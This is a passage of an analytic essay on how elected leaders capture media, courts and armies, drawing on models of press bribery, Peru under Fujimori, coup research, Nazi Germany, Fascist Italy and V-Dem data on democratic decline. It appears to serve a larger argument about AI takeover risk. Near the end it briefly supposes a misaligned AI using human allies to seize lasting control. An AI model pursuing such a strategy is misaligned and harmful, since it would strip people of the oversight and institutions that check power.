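A government can silence news outlets without censoring them by paying them, either in cash or by awarding a contract to another company that the owner controls. Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand*, modelled when this is worthwhile for the government. In their model a politician is either good or bad, and if he is bad, news outlets sometimes obtain proof, which they can hide but can't invent. An outlet that reports the proof alone earns *a* from its audience, and if *m* outlets report it, they share the audience and earn *a/m* each. The politician gains *r* from staying in office. He has to spend *τ* dollars to get one dollar to an outlet, because he may have to hide the payment or make it indirectly. If he fails to silence every outlet, voters find out and replace him.

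One might expect the price of each outlet to fall as their number grows, since each would earn less from a shared story. It doesn't. If all the others keep quiet, the last one has the story to itself and can earn the whole of a, so the politician must pay every outlet as if it were the only one. With n outlets he pays nτa in total, and he will do it only if

n ≤ r/(τa)

Suppose staying in office is worth 30 million dollars to an incumbent, and an outlet would earn 4 million if it alone reported a story. If τ, his cost of getting one dollar to an outlet, is 2, each outlet's silence costs him 8 million, so he can afford to silence three outlets but not four. If the owners are friends who hold government contracts, he might get money to them at no extra cost, and τ would fall to 1.

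| Independent outlets | Cost of silence if τ = 2 (million dollars) | Cost of silence if τ = 1 (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 12 |
| 4 | 32 | 16 |
| 7 | 56 | 28 |
| 8 | 64 | 32 |

With friendly owners, he can therefore silence seven outlets for less than it would have cost him to silence four before. He can also reduce n, or reduce a by taking away advertising. Scheppele reports that the kind of leaders she studies starve opposition newspapers of advertising, and oligarchs with ties to the government then buy them. In November 2018 the owners of more than 400 pro-government outlets in Hungary gave them to a single foundation, and the government exempted the merger from competition review. In the model this reduces n from several hundred to one, but most of these outlets had already lost their independence, so the merger mainly made it harder for any of them to regain it.

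Besley and Prat also let new outlets enter the market. Suppose there is an even chance that proof turns up, so a story is worth 2 million on average, and running an outlet costs half a million. Four outlets can just cover their costs by sharing the story, and at τ = 2 the politician can't afford to silence four. If licensing rules double the cost to a million, honest reporting supports only two outlets, and he can afford to bribe two. A third then enters for the sake of the bribe. The country now has one more outlet than honest reporting could support, but none of the three reports on him, so counting outlets can make a press look freer than it is.

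The study compared 88 countries as a rough check. Where the state owned more than 30 per cent of the market among the five largest newspapers, the head of government had been in office for 12.4 years on average, compared with 5.2 years elsewhere. The researchers warn that this can't show cause, and a long-serving ruler has also had more time to take over newspapers.

Data on actual bribes are rare, but Peru has them. Alberto Fujimori won the presidency in 1990 as a political novice and became popular by ending hyperinflation and defeating a Maoist insurgency. In 1992 he closed Congress and suspended the constitution. By the late 1990s Peru again had a full set of democratic institutions, but Fujimori's intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, was paying many of the people who ran them. Montesinos demanded receipts and filmed the meetings. In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido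 (2004) used these records, along with testimony and press investigations, to work out how much he paid to bribe each of the institutions meant to check the government between 1998 and 2000.

| | Typical monthly bribe | Estimated monthly total | How many he needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | $5,000 to $10,000 in the higher courts | about $250,000 | a majority, such as three of five in the Supreme Court |
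| Opposition politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | under $300,000 | ten more votes in Congress |
| Television owners | $500,000 to $1.5 million for the three main channels | over $3 million | every widely watched channel |

The total for judges is partly a guess because their records are incomplete, but the gap between television and everything else is too large for that to matter. McMillan and Zoido consider whether owners cost more simply because they were richer, but doubt that this fully explains the gap, since most of the channels were deep in debt. Their main explanation is the mechanism in Besley and Prat's model. Any one television owner could ruin Montesinos, whereas he could replace an opposition member of Congress who asked too much. Fujimori's party had 51 of the 120 seats, so Montesinos needed ten of the 69 opposition members. He paid twelve to change sides and five more to stay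 in their parties and inform on their colleagues.

A change in the law had also made judges cheap to bribe. From 1995 the government moved judges to provisional posts, from which it could dismiss them, and 73 per cent of the judiciary held such posts by 1997. Obedient judges then helped the government take control of television. Baruch Ivcher, who owned most of the second-largest channel, says that he turned down an offer of 19 million dollars. In 1997, after the channel had broadcast reports on torture by intelligence agents and on Montesinos's income, the government stripped Ivcher of his Peruvian citizenship. Only citizens could own a television channel, and a judge handed his to minority shareholders loyal to Montesinos. In response, people demonstrated in Lima and the US House of Representatives passed a resolution condemning Peru.

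Montesinos left a few outlets alone. He joked about the small print runs of the independent newspapers, and he never bribed Channel N, a cable station that most Peruvians couldn't afford. In September 2000 Channel N repeatedly broadcast a stolen tape of him paying an opposition congressman $15,000. Activists put up large screens in the streets for people without cable. The bribed channels, no longer able to ignore the tape, began to show it too, and the government collapsed within weeks.

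In Besley and Prat's basic model, one honest outlet is enough to inform every voter. In Peru, however, newspapers had reported corruption for years with little effect on the majority, who never read them. Television mattered because viewers also knew that everyone else was watching. The farmers and townspeople in Weingast's model lacked that knowledge. But publicity doesn't always bring down a government. In 2000, an opposition politician in Ukraine released secret recordings in which President Leonid Kuchma ordered officials to harass his opponents. Thousands protested, and Kuchma waited until they stopped. In Peru, the economy had been weak since 1998 and Fujimori had just won a rigged election, so people were already angry when the tape aired.

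*Media and Political Persuasion* (2011), by the economists Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, measures how television affected votes in the Russian parliamentary election of December 1999. NTV was then the only national channel independent of the government, and about three-quarters of the population could receive it. Whether a town could receive it depended largely on where Soviet engineers had put transmitters for another channel, so towns with and without NTV were otherwise similar once the researchers had adjusted for things such as size and income. Access to NTV cut the vote for the government's party by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points and lowered turnout by 3.8 points.

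The government's party won about 23 per cent nationally, so 8.9 points is a very large effect. It is probably larger than the effect an independent channel would have in most democracies. The party was only a few months old, so its voters lacked the long loyalty that led Americans in Graham and Svolik's experiment to forgive their own side. NTV also wasn't neutral, because its owner backed a rival party. The study still shows that a government can lose a large share of its support in one election because of a single channel it doesn't control. The state-controlled gas company Gazprom took over NTV in April 2001.

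### Reform or capture

Democracies often reform their courts, regulate their media and change their election laws, and Bermeo concedes that such changes are not in themselves antidemocratic. British courts cannot overrule Parliament, for example, and Germany makes it a crime to deny the Holocaust. If a government can be accused of capture for doing what established democracies do, the losing side may be making the accusation only because it dislikes the laws.

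Scheppele describes leaders who capture institutions by borrowing a rule from a respectable country without the rule that makes it harmless there. American states let politicians draw the boundaries of voting districts, but the districts must have nearly equal populations. Germany allows districts to be up to 15 per cent larger or smaller than the average, but its party lists make the final result match the national vote. A leader who combines American boundary-drawing with Germany's size allowance can put his opponents' voters in districts of 115,000 people and his own in districts of 85,000. His side then needs about a quarter fewer people for each seat, and he can defend each rule by pointing to a democracy that has it.

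The institutions under attack may also have faults that justify changing them. Many of the Turkish judges and officers whom Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's early laws weakened had poor democratic credentials, and even his critics saw "a democratizing edge" in some of the changes, as Bermeo notes. In Ecuador, each of Rafael Correa's three elected predecessors had been driven from office early, so he had reasons to fear the existing institutions even if he did not want to stay in power indefinitely.

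Four questions help to separate the cases:

1. Does the change help the people who make it? The British government gave up power over judges in 2005, when an act of Parliament passed most of a minister's role in choosing them to an independent commission. Fidesz, Chávez's coalition and Bukele's party each created or emptied seats and filled them at once.
2. Did anyone outside the governing camp agree? Scheppele would accept changes to the basic rules only from supermajorities that last for some time and respect those who disagree. One party's two-thirds after one election falls short of this. So does a referendum on a single evening, even one like Correa's in 2007, when 82 per cent of voters approved his plan for an assembly to write a new constitution.
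3. Could the next government undo it with the kind of majority that governments usually win? Long terms of office and two-thirds rules are common and can be sensible, but they protect one party when that party alone has filled the posts and written the laws.
4. Do the changes weaken several checks at the same time? An enlarged court may be only an enlarged court. Hungary changed its court, its election law, its media regulator and its retirement rules within about eighteen months, and every change favoured the same party.

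Besley and Prat's model gives a more specific test for media rules, which is whether they make it harder for a government to buy an outlet's silence. Correa banned banks and their shareholders from owning news outlets. On its own, this ban protects the press, because an owner with no other business is harder to reward with a favour. But his government also made journalists legally liable for information that officials did not consider "true, verified, opportune [and] contextualized", so it could punish inconvenient stories instead of buying silence.

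The questions should be asked about all leaders, including those the reader likes. The Hungarian government that replaced Orbán in 2026 is repairing damage, but it has used its own two-thirds majority to end the terms of officials he left behind, so the same questions apply to it.

Hungary and El Salvador are easy to judge by these questions, but Turkey was much harder to judge at the time. Its 2010 amendments let the president name 14 of the 17 constitutional judges, but they came in a package of two dozen, many of them welcome, and a majority of voters approved the package in a referendum. The pattern became plain only in 2014, when a new law gave the justice minister more power over judges and more than 3,000 of them lost their posts within six months. Waiting for a clear answer to the fourth question would have taken a careful observer about four years, during which Erdoğan's party won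 another general election.

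## Winning the obedience of police and soldiers

On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish army tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. His government had spent six years gaining control of the courts, but judges couldn't stop the soldiers. He survived because most soldiers and police didn't join the rebels and because angry crowds surrounded the tanks. A government can change a court's membership by passing a law, but if it tries to replace army officers, they may remove the government first. Winning control of force is therefore a separate and more dangerous step.

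A leader can control a country's institutions without controlling its police and soldiers, or the other way round. Viktor Orbán had controlled Hungary's main institutions for more than a decade when he lost the 2026 election, and he left office. To stay, he would have needed police and soldiers willing to defy the voters for him. Nayib Bukele tried force before he controlled El Salvador's institutions. In February 2020, when his opponents still held the legislature, he walked into the chamber with 50 heavily armed soldiers and police and gave the deputies a week to approve a loan for his security plan. The supreme court ruled a few days later that he had violated the constitution, and he withdrew the threat. Fifteen months later, his party had enough seats in the legislature to dismiss the court's constitutional judges by a vote.

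*The Trump Self-Coup Attempt* (Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze, 2022) compares nine self-coup attempts in countries that were at least minimally democratic. In eight of them, the attempt succeeded when the army backed it and failed when it didn't. The presidents who closed legislatures in Pakistan, Uruguay and Peru had the army's support, while those who tried something similar in Guatemala, Indonesia, Ecuador and the Gambia did not. The exception is Bukele's visit to the legislature, which the paper counts as a failed self-coup even though the army backed him.

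The pattern shows that the army's choice matters but doesn't explain how the army chooses, and an army often waits to see what everyone else does. When Ecuador's president, Lucio Gutiérrez, tried to retire the whole supreme court in 2005, congress voted to depose him, and the army withdrew its support only after he refused to go. According to a footnote in the same article, troops from neighbouring countries forced out the Gambia's president.

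### The winning side

Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power*, studied 471 coup attempts made between 1950 and 2000 and spent 300 hours interviewing people who had taken part in coups, many of them officers in Ghana. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of the Ghanaian officers told Singh their political beliefs had little to do with which side they backed. They felt responsible for their men and wanted to be on the winning side. Singh rejects the common views that a coup is a battle won by the stronger or more skilful side, or an election in which each officer backs the side he prefers.

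Singh therefore describes a coup as a coordination game, like the one between Weingast's farmers and townspeople. Soldiers in the same army rarely want to kill each other or start a civil war, so most join whichever side they expect the rest to join. They can guess wrong, and an unpopular side can win if enough of them make the same mistake.

The same reasoning applies when the person giving the illegal order is the president. Suppose he tells a colonel to close parliament. If the colonel ends up on the same side as most other officers, he keeps his career, which is worth 5 to him. If he ends up on the other side he goes to prison, which is worth −20. He also dislikes the order, so obeying it costs him 3 either way. Let p be the chance, in his view, that most other officers will obey. Obeying is worth 5p − 20(1 − p) − 3 and refusing is worth 5(1 − p) − 20p, so he obeys if

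p > 1/2 + 3/(2 × 25) = 0.56

where 25 is the gap between being on the winning side and being on the losing one. A colonel who admires the president, and gains 3 from obeying, does so if p is above 0.44. The critic and the admirer behave differently only when p lies between those two numbers. If the penalty for choosing wrongly were milder and the gap only 7, the two thresholds would be 0.71 and 0.29, and their opinions of the president would matter much more.

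An army can thus act against the wishes of most of its members. In Filan's interview, Tom Davidson describes an army in which two-thirds of the members back the existing government but don't know that about one another. If they hear only that everyone has accepted a new leader, and nobody dares to deny it, they may accept him too. A president already in office has an advantage because officers are used to seeing each other obey him, so p starts high. The political scientists John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright write in The African Mirror's *What is a self-coup?* that self-coups succeed far more often than ordinary coups, and this advantage may be part of the reason.

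Orbach mainly criticizes Singh for leaving out what soldiers believe. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and his data start in 1950, so they miss the coups of interwar Europe and Japan. In July 1944, a group of German officers tried to kill Hitler and take over the state. Both they and their opponents believed that ordinary soldiers would not follow the plotters while Hitler was alive, and the plot collapsed when it became clear that he had survived. In February 1936, junior officers occupied central Tokyo, and some undecided commanders considered joining them until Emperor Hirohito ordered the army to put the revolt down. After that, nobody of importance could support the rebels, since most Japanese soldiers regarded his word as final.

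Both cases fit the colonel's arithmetic if prior persuasion mainly changes p. A German general who privately despised Hitler still had to command men who admired him, and he knew that every other general had the same problem. When a leader has persuaded millions of people, each officer expects the other officers to support him, so even those who were never persuaded may obey.

Civilian opinion seems to be a poorer guide to what soldiers will do. In Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, a reviewer of Singh's book recalls predicting that a coup in Lesotho was unlikely because surveys showed that its citizens overwhelmingly rejected military rule. The reviewer concedes that earlier opinion should not be expected to predict support for a coup. But civilians matter once they are in the street. In Turkey, the rebels took over a major television station and broadcast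 to the nation, while Erdoğan addressed the country through an aide's phone. All the major opposition parties denounced the coup, though they had strong reasons to want him gone.

### Keeping an army from turning on its ruler

Rulers who fear their officers try to make a coup harder to organise, which political scientists call coup-proofing. These rulers promote loyal people, move commanders around before they can build a following, purge rivals, or create a second armed force outside the army's command. All of these make an officer less sure that others would join him in a plot. *Coup-Proofing and Civil War* (Sudduth, 2016) distinguishes these methods from paying officers to keep them content. Paying the army well makes officers less inclined to rebel but better able to, and the research Sudduth reviews links higher military spending to more successful coups.

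Coup-proofing makes an army fight badly, because its commanders are chosen for loyalty and its units are kept from training together. This is why Saddam Hussein's army performed poorly against Iran and Muammar Gaddafi's performed poorly in Chad. It is also uncertain how well coup-proofing prevents coups. Sudduth reviews one study of sub-Saharan Africa in which purging rivals and their ethnic groups from the government made coup attempts less likely. In another, large paramilitary forces reduced both attempts and successes, but the number of separate forces made no difference.

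*Preventing Coups d'état*, an article by the political scientist Erica De Bruin, finds that a second armed force makes coups less likely to succeed but not less frequent. Creating one raises the odds of an attempt in the following year, because the army resents its new rival. The second force seems to protect the ruler mainly because some soldiers expect to lose their position if the plotters win, which gives them a reason to resist. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* reports that this incentive mattered much more than any difficulty in coordinating in De Bruin's sixteen case studies, four of them successful coups. Her evidence concerns attempts by soldiers to remove a ruler, and De Bruin (2021), in *6+1 Questions*, notes that her book doesn't cover self-coups.

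Building such a force usually takes years, and the army may strike before it is ready, but a leader with a mass movement behind him may already have one.

### Germany, January 1933 to August 1934

The Nazi party won 37 per cent of the vote in July 1932 and 33 per cent in November, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum. It was the largest party but never won a majority in a free election. These votes made Hitler worth bargaining with, but he became chancellor because Franz von Papen, a former chancellor, and other conservatives persuaded the 85-year-old president, Paul von Hindenburg, to appoint him. The conservatives wanted to use the Nazis' popularity for their own purposes and thought they could control Hitler.

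The table counts days from his appointment and shows whose cooperation each step required.

| Date | Day | What happened | Who had to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January 1933 | 0 | Hindenburg appoints Hitler chancellor | The president and conservative politicians |
| 22 February | 23 | Hermann Göring, a Nazi who runs Prussia's interior ministry, begins making members of Nazi and nationalist paramilitary groups auxiliary policemen | The paramilitaries and the police alongside them |
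| 28 February | 29 | The Reichstag Fire Decree suspends civil rights after an arson attack on parliament | The president, who signs it |
| 23 March | 52 | The Enabling Act lets the cabinet make laws without parliament | Two-thirds of the deputies voting, including the Catholic Centre Party |
| 7 April | 67 | A civil service law lets the government remove Jews and political opponents | Officials who apply it |
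| 14 July | 165 | A law bans all parties but the Nazi party | Police and courts that enforce it |
| 30 June 1934 | 516 | Hitler orders the killing of the leaders of the SA, the Nazis' own paramilitary force | The SS, a rival Nazi force, and the army |
| 2 August 1934 | 549 | Hindenburg dies, and soldiers swear obedience to Hitler personally | The army's leaders, who wrote the oath |

On day 23, people the Nazis had already persuaded became enforcers, as 50,000 armed paramilitaries began patrolling beside the regular police in Prussia, Germany's largest state. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Nazification of the German Police, 1933–1939* recounts that five days earlier Göring had told Prussian policemen they would not be punished for shooting a Communist and might be disciplined for failing to. The order gave even policemen who disliked the Nazis a reason to comply. The museum's *Nazi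 Political Violence in 1933* estimates that the authorities put 40,000 to 50,000 opponents into "protective custody" in March and April.

The new Nazi government replaced police chiefs but kept most of their men. In Cologne it removed 31 officers out of about 2,600 under the civil service law. Most policemen adjusted quickly, without having to be converted first. The police were not fully centralised under Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, until 1936, so part of the process was slow even in Germany.

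The parliamentary election of 5 March 1933 took place 34 days after Hitler became chancellor. With the paramilitaries already on the streets and thousands of opponents in jail, the Nazis won 44 per cent of the vote and had a majority only with their conservative allies. They needed two-thirds to pass the Enabling Act, and got it by keeping the Communist deputies out and winning the votes of the Centre Party, while SA men crowded the hall. Only the Social Democrats voted against the act.

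Hitler won over the army last. The Treaty of Versailles limited it to 100,000 men, while the SA had perhaps three million by 1934. The SA's leader, Ernst Röhm, wanted to replace the professional army with a people's army. The generals reacted much as De Bruin's findings about rival forces would suggest. *Hitler Purges Storm Troopers, Executes Opponents*, from the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, reports that they demanded that the SA be eliminated as a condition for letting the government stay in power. Hitler needed their support to succeed Hindenburg as president, so he purged the SA, his own movement's force. The army gave the SS logistical support for the killings.

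In August 1934, Germany's generals wrote an oath of "unconditional obedience" to Hitler, which he hadn't asked for. They hoped to win his favour and to influence how the army would fit into the new state, as the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *German Military Oaths* describes. Hitler wrote to thank the defence minister for the oath, and many officers later cited it as their reason for not resisting him.

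How long Hitler took to gain control therefore depends on who might have stopped him. A voter who regretted her choice had no free election after November 1932. Rival parties remained legal for 165 days after he became chancellor. The generals could probably have removed him until the summer of 1934, but by then they had what they wanted from him. In the earlier notation, C was a few weeks for the voter and up to 549 days for the general. Germany is an extreme case, though, because its chancellors had governed largely through emergency decrees signed by Hindenburg since 1930, unemployment was catastrophic, and few movements have had a private army larger than the state's.

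### Italy, 1922 to 1926

Benito Mussolini also had a paramilitary movement and was appointed by the head of state. In October 1922, as his Blackshirts converged on Rome, the prime minister asked King Victor Emmanuel III to declare martial law. The king refused and appointed Mussolini prime minister. Mussolini's Fascists held 35 of the 535 seats in the Chamber of Deputies, and he took office on 31 October with a coalition cabinet.

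Mussolini turned the Blackshirts into a state militia early in 1923. That November parliament passed an election law that gave two-thirds of the seats to the largest list if it won a quarter of the vote, and in April 1924 his list won about two-thirds of the vote in a violent election. In June Fascists murdered Giacomo Matteotti, a Socialist deputy who had denounced the violence in parliament. Many Italians turned against the government, the opposition deputies walked out of the chamber, and for several months Mussolini seemed likely to fall. The opposition hoped the king would dismiss him, but the king did nothing. On 3 January 1925 Mussolini took responsibility for what had happened and began closing opposition newspapers and organisations. His government dissolved the other parties in November 1926, just over four years after he took office, whereas Hitler's government did so in five and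 a half months.

Italians, unlike Germans, had time to see what kind of government they had. They recognized it in 1924, while a free press was still reporting on it, but they could not act without the king. He also kept the army's loyalty, because soldiers still swore allegiance to him. In July 1943, with the Allies in Sicily, he dismissed Mussolini, and police arrested Mussolini that afternoon. After Hindenburg's death, no one in Germany could have dismissed Hitler in this way.

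### Popular and unpopular presidents

Both dictators had persuaded millions of people, so their cases can't show whether an unpopular leader would have failed. Three presidents who sent or called for troops against a legislature allow a rough comparison.

Alberto Fujimori closed Peru's Congress on 5 April 1992. His party held 32 of the 180 seats in the lower house, and Congress was resisting the emergency powers he wanted against the Maoist guerrillas. The army surrounded the building with tanks. He had prepared by making a loyal general, Nicolás Hermoza, head of the army in December 1991, under a new law that let presidents disregard seniority. Polls in the days after the closure found up to 75 per cent approval for what he had done, and his own rating stayed above 60 per cent until mid-1993, according to *State Reform Coalitions and the Neoliberal Autogolpe in Peru*. People may have approved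 because he had succeeded. Before the closure, probably a little over half of Peruvians approved of him.

President Pedro Castillo of Peru was facing his third impeachment vote when he announced, shortly before noon on 7 December 2022, that he was dissolving Congress and would rule by decree. About 30 per cent of Peruvians approved of him, and about 10 per cent approved of Congress. His opponents had not been sure they had enough votes to remove him that day. Ministers began resigning within the hour, the armed forces and police announced that they would not support him, and about two hours after his speech Congress removed him by 101 votes to 6. Police arrested him the same afternoon. Ministers, commanders and legislators had all had to choose a side at the same time, and almost none of them expected Castillo to win.

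In South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late on 3 December 2024. He had won office by less than one percentage point, and Gallup Korea had put his approval at 19 per cent the week before. Soldiers entered the National Assembly building but didn't stop deputies from meeting. About two and a half hours after the declaration, all 190 deputies present, 18 of them from Yoon's own party, voted to end martial law, as Chin and Wright describe. Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the deputies out, which Yoon denied.

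| | Fujimori, 1992 | Castillo, 2022 | Yoon, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | probably just over 50% | about 30% | 19% |
| Army's response | closed Congress with tanks | refused | deployed, then held back |
| Outcome | ruled until 2000 | Congress removed him in about 2 hours | vote after 2.5 hours, lifted after 6 |

The most popular of the three presidents succeeded and the other two failed, but this would happen by chance a third of the time even if popularity made no difference. Fujimori, unlike the others, had also arranged the army's support in advance, and officers may have cared more about his war on the guerrillas than about his ratings. One reading of Castillo's fall, in World Politics Review's *Coup or Democracy in Action?* (2022), is that the country rejected his move because it had lived through Fujimori's in 1992.

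Other events in Peru suggest that its officers were guided more by legality than by public opinion. After the 2021 election, retired soldiers marched in Lima to demand a coup to keep Castillo from taking office, but serving officers ignored them, according to the former defence minister Nuria Esparch (2023), in *Coups to Save Democracy*. In 2022, officers refused to help Castillo break the law. His lawful successor, Dina Boluarte, was less popular than he had been, but the security forces obeyed her. RealClearWorld's *Peru and the Thorny Challenge of Political Transitions* (2023) reports that they killed almost 50 people during protests against her.

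Soldiers used to obeying lawful orders may also obey a president who breaks the law under cover of his office. In *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups*, Grewal (2024) argues that weak and apolitical armies are the most likely to go along with a self-coup, because they have something to gain from the president and see refusing an order as meddling in politics. His evidence comes partly from Tunisia, where the army obeyed President Kais Saied's order to shut parliament in July 2021. South Korea's army had stayed out of politics for decades, which may help explain why its troops went to the Assembly at all.

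Other cases show that a leader can seize power without being popular, and that popularity doesn't guarantee success. General Chun Doo-hwan had never won an election when his troops closed South Korea's National Assembly in May 1980, and he ruled for almost eight years. Donald Trump had just received 74 million votes when he tried to stop Congress from certifying his defeat in January 2021, which Pion-Berlin and colleagues class as a failed self-coup. The heads of the US armed services signed a memorandum confirming that Joe Biden would be inaugurated.

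These cases are too few to show how much prior persuasion improves a leader's chances with his army. They also leave out the most persuasive leaders, because presidents tend to attempt self-coups when they lack the legislative seats to pass what they want. A leader as successful with voters as Orbán was in 2010 can get his way through parliament, without the army's help.

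## How often and how fast elected leaders convert popularity into control

According to premise 2, people who win influence by persuasion usually convert it into control, and quickly. Studies of conversion cover Orbán, Chávez and Bukele because these leaders did so. The studies leave out leaders like Angela Merkel, whose party came first in four German elections in a row and who governed for sixteen years without packing the constitutional court. Testing "usually" requires counting the leaders who left the courts alone, and testing "quickly" requires dates. Political scientists have mostly counted countries rather than leaders, which gives a partial answer to both questions.

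### What counts as a decline

The most detailed data come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. More than 4,000 experts rate countries on questions such as how hard the government tries to censor the media, and V-Dem combines the ratings into indices that run from 0 to 1. Its electoral democracy index covers the quality of elections and freedom of expression, the media and association. V-Dem's Episodes of Regime Transformation dataset lists periods when this index rose or fell substantially.

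An autocratization episode is a continuous period in which a country becomes substantially less democratic. *How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) identifies these episodes from changes in a democracy index. An episode begins when the index falls by at least 0.01 in one year, and it counts only if the total fall reaches 0.10. It ends if the index rises by 0.03 in one year or by 0.10 over five years, or if five years pass without another fall.

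| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Total fall | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

By year 4 the country has lost 0.09, which is too little to count as an episode. In year 5 the total loss passes 0.10, and the researchers record an episode that began in year 1. The rise of 0.04 in year 6 ends the episode, with year 5 as its last year. If voters or judges had stopped the decline in year 4, it would never have entered the data. Because the dataset leaves out leaders who were stopped early, it overstates the chance that a decline in its second year will end democracy.

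Democratic breakdown is the point at which a country stops counting as a democracy. V-Dem separates democracies from electoral autocracies, which hold multiparty elections that are not free and fair. A democracy has broken down if it becomes an electoral autocracy and then either holds an election or remains an electoral autocracy for five years, or if it stops holding multiparty elections for its government.

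The electoral index doesn't cover the power of judges and parliament to check the government, which V-Dem measures separately. A leader who only packs a court therefore doesn't start an episode. Orbán had captured Hungary's Constitutional Court by 2013, but *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classes the country as an electoral autocracy only from 2018. A leader may have controlled the courts for years before the dataset records the loss of free elections.

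### How often democracies decline and break down

Boese and colleagues count 4,374 country-years between 1900 and 2019 in which a democracy not already in decline could have begun one. A decline began in 96 of them, or 2.2 per cent. Since 1993 the rate has been closer to 3 per cent. By the end of 2019, 84 of the 96 declines had ended, 65 of them (77 per cent) in the breakdown of democracy.

The V-Dem Institute published a policy brief in January 2025 that makes the same contrast for whole countries. Since 1994, 54 per cent of democracies have had no such decline. Where a decline did begin, at any time since 1900, democracy broke down in roughly 80 per cent of cases. Multiplying the two gives a rough idea of how common breakdown is:

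0.46 × 0.80 = 0.37

Democracies already in decline usually break down, but only a little more than a third of all democracies did so at some point in three decades.

The 54 per cent covers the period since 1994, while the 80 per cent goes back to 1900. According to the brief, democracy has broken down in 41 of the 49 episodes since 1994 with a known outcome, or 84 per cent, which would raise the product to 39 per cent. Neither product is exact, because some countries had more than one episode, but the difference in dates changes the result little.

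The 84 per cent is probably also too high because it excludes fifteen episodes that had no outcome yet. A country that breaks down during a decline is counted at once, whereas a survivor is counted only when its decline has stopped. If all fifteen had survived, the share would have been 41 of 64, or 64 per cent, so breakdown would still have been the more common outcome. If all had broken down, the share would have been 88 per cent.

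Nord and colleagues count 44 countries in decline in 2025, home to 41 per cent of the world's population. Of these, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and 15 of the 28 have broken down. That is only 54 per cent, but the researchers identified eight of the other 13 in the last two years, so those countries have had little time to break down. The number of countries in decline has fallen from a record of 50 in 2021. Re: Russia's *Autocracy 2025*, which compares the latest count with 2015–2020, gives grounds for cautious hope that the wave has passed its peak. Nord and colleagues are more guarded, because some declines ended only when the country had become a stable autocracy, and because later revisions may add episodes to the recent years.

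### Popular leaders who never tried

Most democracies have had several governments since 1994, so the share of leaders who presided over a breakdown must be much smaller than 37 per cent. If a decline has a 3 per cent chance of beginning each year, the chance that one begins during a four-year term is 1 − 0.97⁴, or 11.5 per cent. If 77 per cent of those declines end in breakdown, about 9 per cent of terms include the start of a decline that ends in breakdown.

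A defender of premise 2 can object that most of those leaders never had much influence to convert. A prime minister who depends on three coalition partners can't rewrite the constitution. The premise is about people who have won a lot of support, so they should be compared with each other. But even if every one of these breakdowns came from the most popular fifth of leaders, that group's rate would be five times as high, or about 44 per cent, which is still short of "usually". The breakdowns would have to come from fewer than about one leader in six before a majority of that group converted. Leaders with the kind of majority Orbán had in 2010 may usually convert it into control, but the episode data can't show this, because they list countries and years and don't record the size of each leader's following.

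They also don't record how the people responsible for a decline came to power. In March 2012 soldiers overthrew the elected government of Mali, and Boese and colleagues treat this as a failure of democracy like any other, though the officers had no popularity to convert. Coups, one-party takeovers and foreign invasions were the main forms of decline from the 1920s to the 1970s, according to research reviewed in *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2022). Some recent declines also have no popular leader behind them. Nord and colleagues write that Peru doesn't fit the usual pattern of a president gathering power. The country has had seven presidents since its decline began in 2021, and voters directly elected only one of them to the post.

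Restricting the count to recent decades helps because, according to the V-Dem Institute's brief, elected leaders are now the main drivers of democratic decline. But the count still includes the military takeovers in Burkina Faso in 2022 and Niger in 2023. Counting only breakdowns caused by popular leaders would lower the estimate of one term in eleven, while counting only leaders with large followings would raise it. These data aren't enough to tell which correction is larger.

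Premise 2 also covers people who never run a country, such as preachers, company founders and advisers. Savonarola had more influence over Florence than most prime ministers have over their cabinets, but he didn't convert it into control. National datasets omit all such people, who far outnumber heads of government.

The rate can depend heavily on which episodes are counted. Our World in Data's *Democratic change* (2026) reports that episodes in the V-Dem data lead to a change between democracy and autocracy only about 32 per cent of the time. This is compatible with the 77 per cent because the lower figure covers movement in both directions and includes democracies that became more democratic and dictatorships that became harsher, neither of which could produce such a change.

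Most popular leaders don't convert their popularity into control. They may not want to, or they may want to but expect to fail. Boese and colleagues found some evidence for the second explanation. Democracies whose courts constrained the government more strongly were less likely to enter a decline, and less likely to break down if they did. Constraints from parliaments had no clear association with either outcome. Richer countries entered fewer declines but were no more likely to survive them. These are correlations, and a government that respects its courts may simply have no plans to abuse its power.

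If courts hold ambitious leaders back, they might also hold back the human allies of a misaligned AI. If most leaders don't want to rule forever, their restraint is weak evidence about an AI that does. Whether the low rate of conversion among human leaders applies to premise 4 therefore depends on which explanation is right.

### Courts and parliaments first, elections last

The order of events affects how long people can still act. Sato and colleagues examined all 69 episodes that took place in democracies and had ended by 2021, and found that democracy broke down in 62 of them. They sorted 31 V-Dem indicators into three groups: checks on the government by courts and parliament, scrutiny by the media and civil society, and control by voters through elections and parties.

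Their method comes from evolutionary biology and compares two indicators at a time. Suppose a country's courts and elections both start at 4 on a scale from 0 to 4. The courts fall to 3, then 2, then 1 while elections stay at 4, and then elections fall to 2. This gives five combinations of scores, and elections score higher than courts in four of them. Because this is more than half, the researchers infer that the courts declined earlier. They repeat this for every pair of indicators and rank the results.

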